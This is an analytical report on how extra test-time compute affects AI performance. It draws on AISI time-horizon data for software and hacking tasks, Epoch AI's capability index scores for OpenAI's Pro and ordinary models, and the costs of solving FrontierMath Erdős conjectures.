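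To see how compute grows with task length, AISI took the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens, by any model, at each of 289 software and hacking tasks. It found that the tokens required grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. At a power of 1.0, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice the tokens. At 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many, so longer tasks use fewer tokens per hour of human work.

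AISI's rounded examples suggest the opposite. It says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and an hour-long task takes millions, or about 1,000 times the tokens for 60 times the human time. On those figures, the model's cost relative to a person's would rise about seventeenfold. AISI says its detailed analysis is forthcoming, and the trend in relative cost is unclear until it appears. The data also exclude tasks that no model solved.

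AISI then estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is how long humans take on hacking tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. With 2.5 million tokens, the horizon was about 40 minutes for one recent model and roughly 2 hours for the leading models. With 50 million tokens, the horizons were about 4 hours and 14 hours, respectively.

The weaker model with the large budget therefore did better than the leading models with the small one. With equal budgets it stayed behind, and the gap grew from about 80 minutes to 10 hours, although the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5. Compute and model quality look like complements when the gap is measured in hours, but much more like substitutes when it is measured as a ratio, because the weaker model gained nearly the same multiple from the extra tokens.

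Twenty times the tokens made the time horizon only six or seven times as long. If compute only had to grow in proportion to task length, the horizon would have grown twentyfold. Some of the extra budget therefore went to tasks near the limits of the models' ability, where progress takes more compute relative to the time a person would need. AISI adds that the time horizon grew about 60% faster over the past year at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so the apparent speed of progress also depends on the budget.

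### What OpenAI's Pro versions add

OpenAI sells some models in an ordinary and a Pro version, and Epoch AI scores both on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If the Pro version is the same model with more test-time compute, the difference between their scores shows how much the extra compute helps.

Epoch AI builds the index from scores on 59 benchmarks, including mathematics, programming, chess puzzles and software use. It adjusts the scores so that random guessing earns zero, corrects for known errors in the tests, and fits a statistical model that gives each of 264 AI models a single number. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. By September 2026 the leading score was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The increase is about 15 points a year.

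Epoch AI lists the following scores, with uncertainty intervals in brackets. The last column shows how long the same gain would take if scores rose 15 points a year.

| Model | Ordinary version | Pro version | Gain | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (147.3 to 156.3) | 150.5 (147.4 to 157.3) | 0.5 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 (151.2 to 160.3) | 154.7 (152.2 to 161.4) | 1.0 | 3 weeks |
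| GPT-5.4 | 156.2 (153.7 to 163.8) | 157.9 (155.4 to 165.5) | 1.7 | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 (156.4 to 165.9) | 161.3 (158.4 to 170.3) | 2.7 | 9 weeks |

Each Pro version scored below the next ordinary model. GPT-5 Pro closed about an eighth of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.4 Pro closed about 70% of the gap to GPT-5.5. The Pro version's advantage also grew with each generation, which may mean that stronger models make better use of extra compute.

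The evidence for either trend is weak, because the intervals for the two versions overlap almost completely in every generation. A real difference is still possible, since errors in the underlying benchmarks may push both scores in the same direction, but Epoch AI gives no interval for the difference. The index also accepts any model with at least four benchmark scores, so the two versions may have been scored on different benchmarks.

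Individual results can be noisy too. In each of two runs on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems, but only four were the same in both runs. Epoch AI later put the error rate in that version of the test at 40%.

Epoch AI's data do not show how a Pro version differs from the ordinary one or how much more compute it uses. If OpenAI also trained the Pro version differently, some of the gain comes from training. Without a figure for the extra compute, the comparison cannot show how much compute substitutes for a given improvement in the model.

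The index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across all effort settings, so the ordinary versions are already thinking for a long time. The Pro versions show the value of thinking even longer. The estimate of two to nine weeks of progress covers only this extra thinking, and the first few thousand tokens of thinking are probably worth much more.

Long thinking did not close the gap between large and small models either. GPT-5 mini at high effort scored 4 points below GPT-5, and the still smaller GPT-5 nano scored 9 points below. The corresponding gaps for GPT-5.4 were 7 and 10 points. These gaps are several times as large as the gains from the Pro versions, although OpenAI's smaller models may differ from the full ones in training as well as size.

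### Unsolved problems at $300 each

Strong models eventually run out of room to improve on most benchmarks, but not on unsolved mathematics problems. These problems are well suited to test-time compute when a program can check every proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures, mostly by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were all open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

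Each model made one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets and some with a different agent set-up. Astra solved five conjectures across all attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
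|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The three additional successes each cost more than $300, so the original limit would have excluded them. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. With failed attempts included, the three additional solutions cost more than $65,000 each.

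These counts are weak evidence about the difference between the models. A model that could solve problems 74 and 126 half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. More importantly, only Astra received the larger budgets, so the results do not show whether GPT-5.5 with $3,000 could have done what Astra did with $218.

These results are also weak evidence about Astra's ceiling, because it made two to five attempts at most of the problems it did not solve. Three failures in a row rule out only success rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. Astra could solve some of these problems a third of the time and still have failed every attempt.

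The count also depends on what the benchmark includes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark, notes that three of the 68 conjectures are rival answers to one question, so proving one would settle all three. Writing a proof in Lean can also take far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem in an 18-page proof, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to build up a result that Lean's library lacked. A model with the right idea could spend its $300 on that work and score nothing.

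Announcements by AI companies are harder still to interpret. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI reported that an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems with tokens worth roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per problem, a fiftieth of the cost per solution in Epoch AI's benchmark run, but Epoch AI's figure includes every failed attempt, while OpenAI's covers only the tokens needed to find the solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions of this kind as "a numerator without a denominator".

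By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. So another system solved at least some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve at $300 only weeks earlier. Without knowing how much compute and how many failed attempts went into that release, outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from a larger budget.
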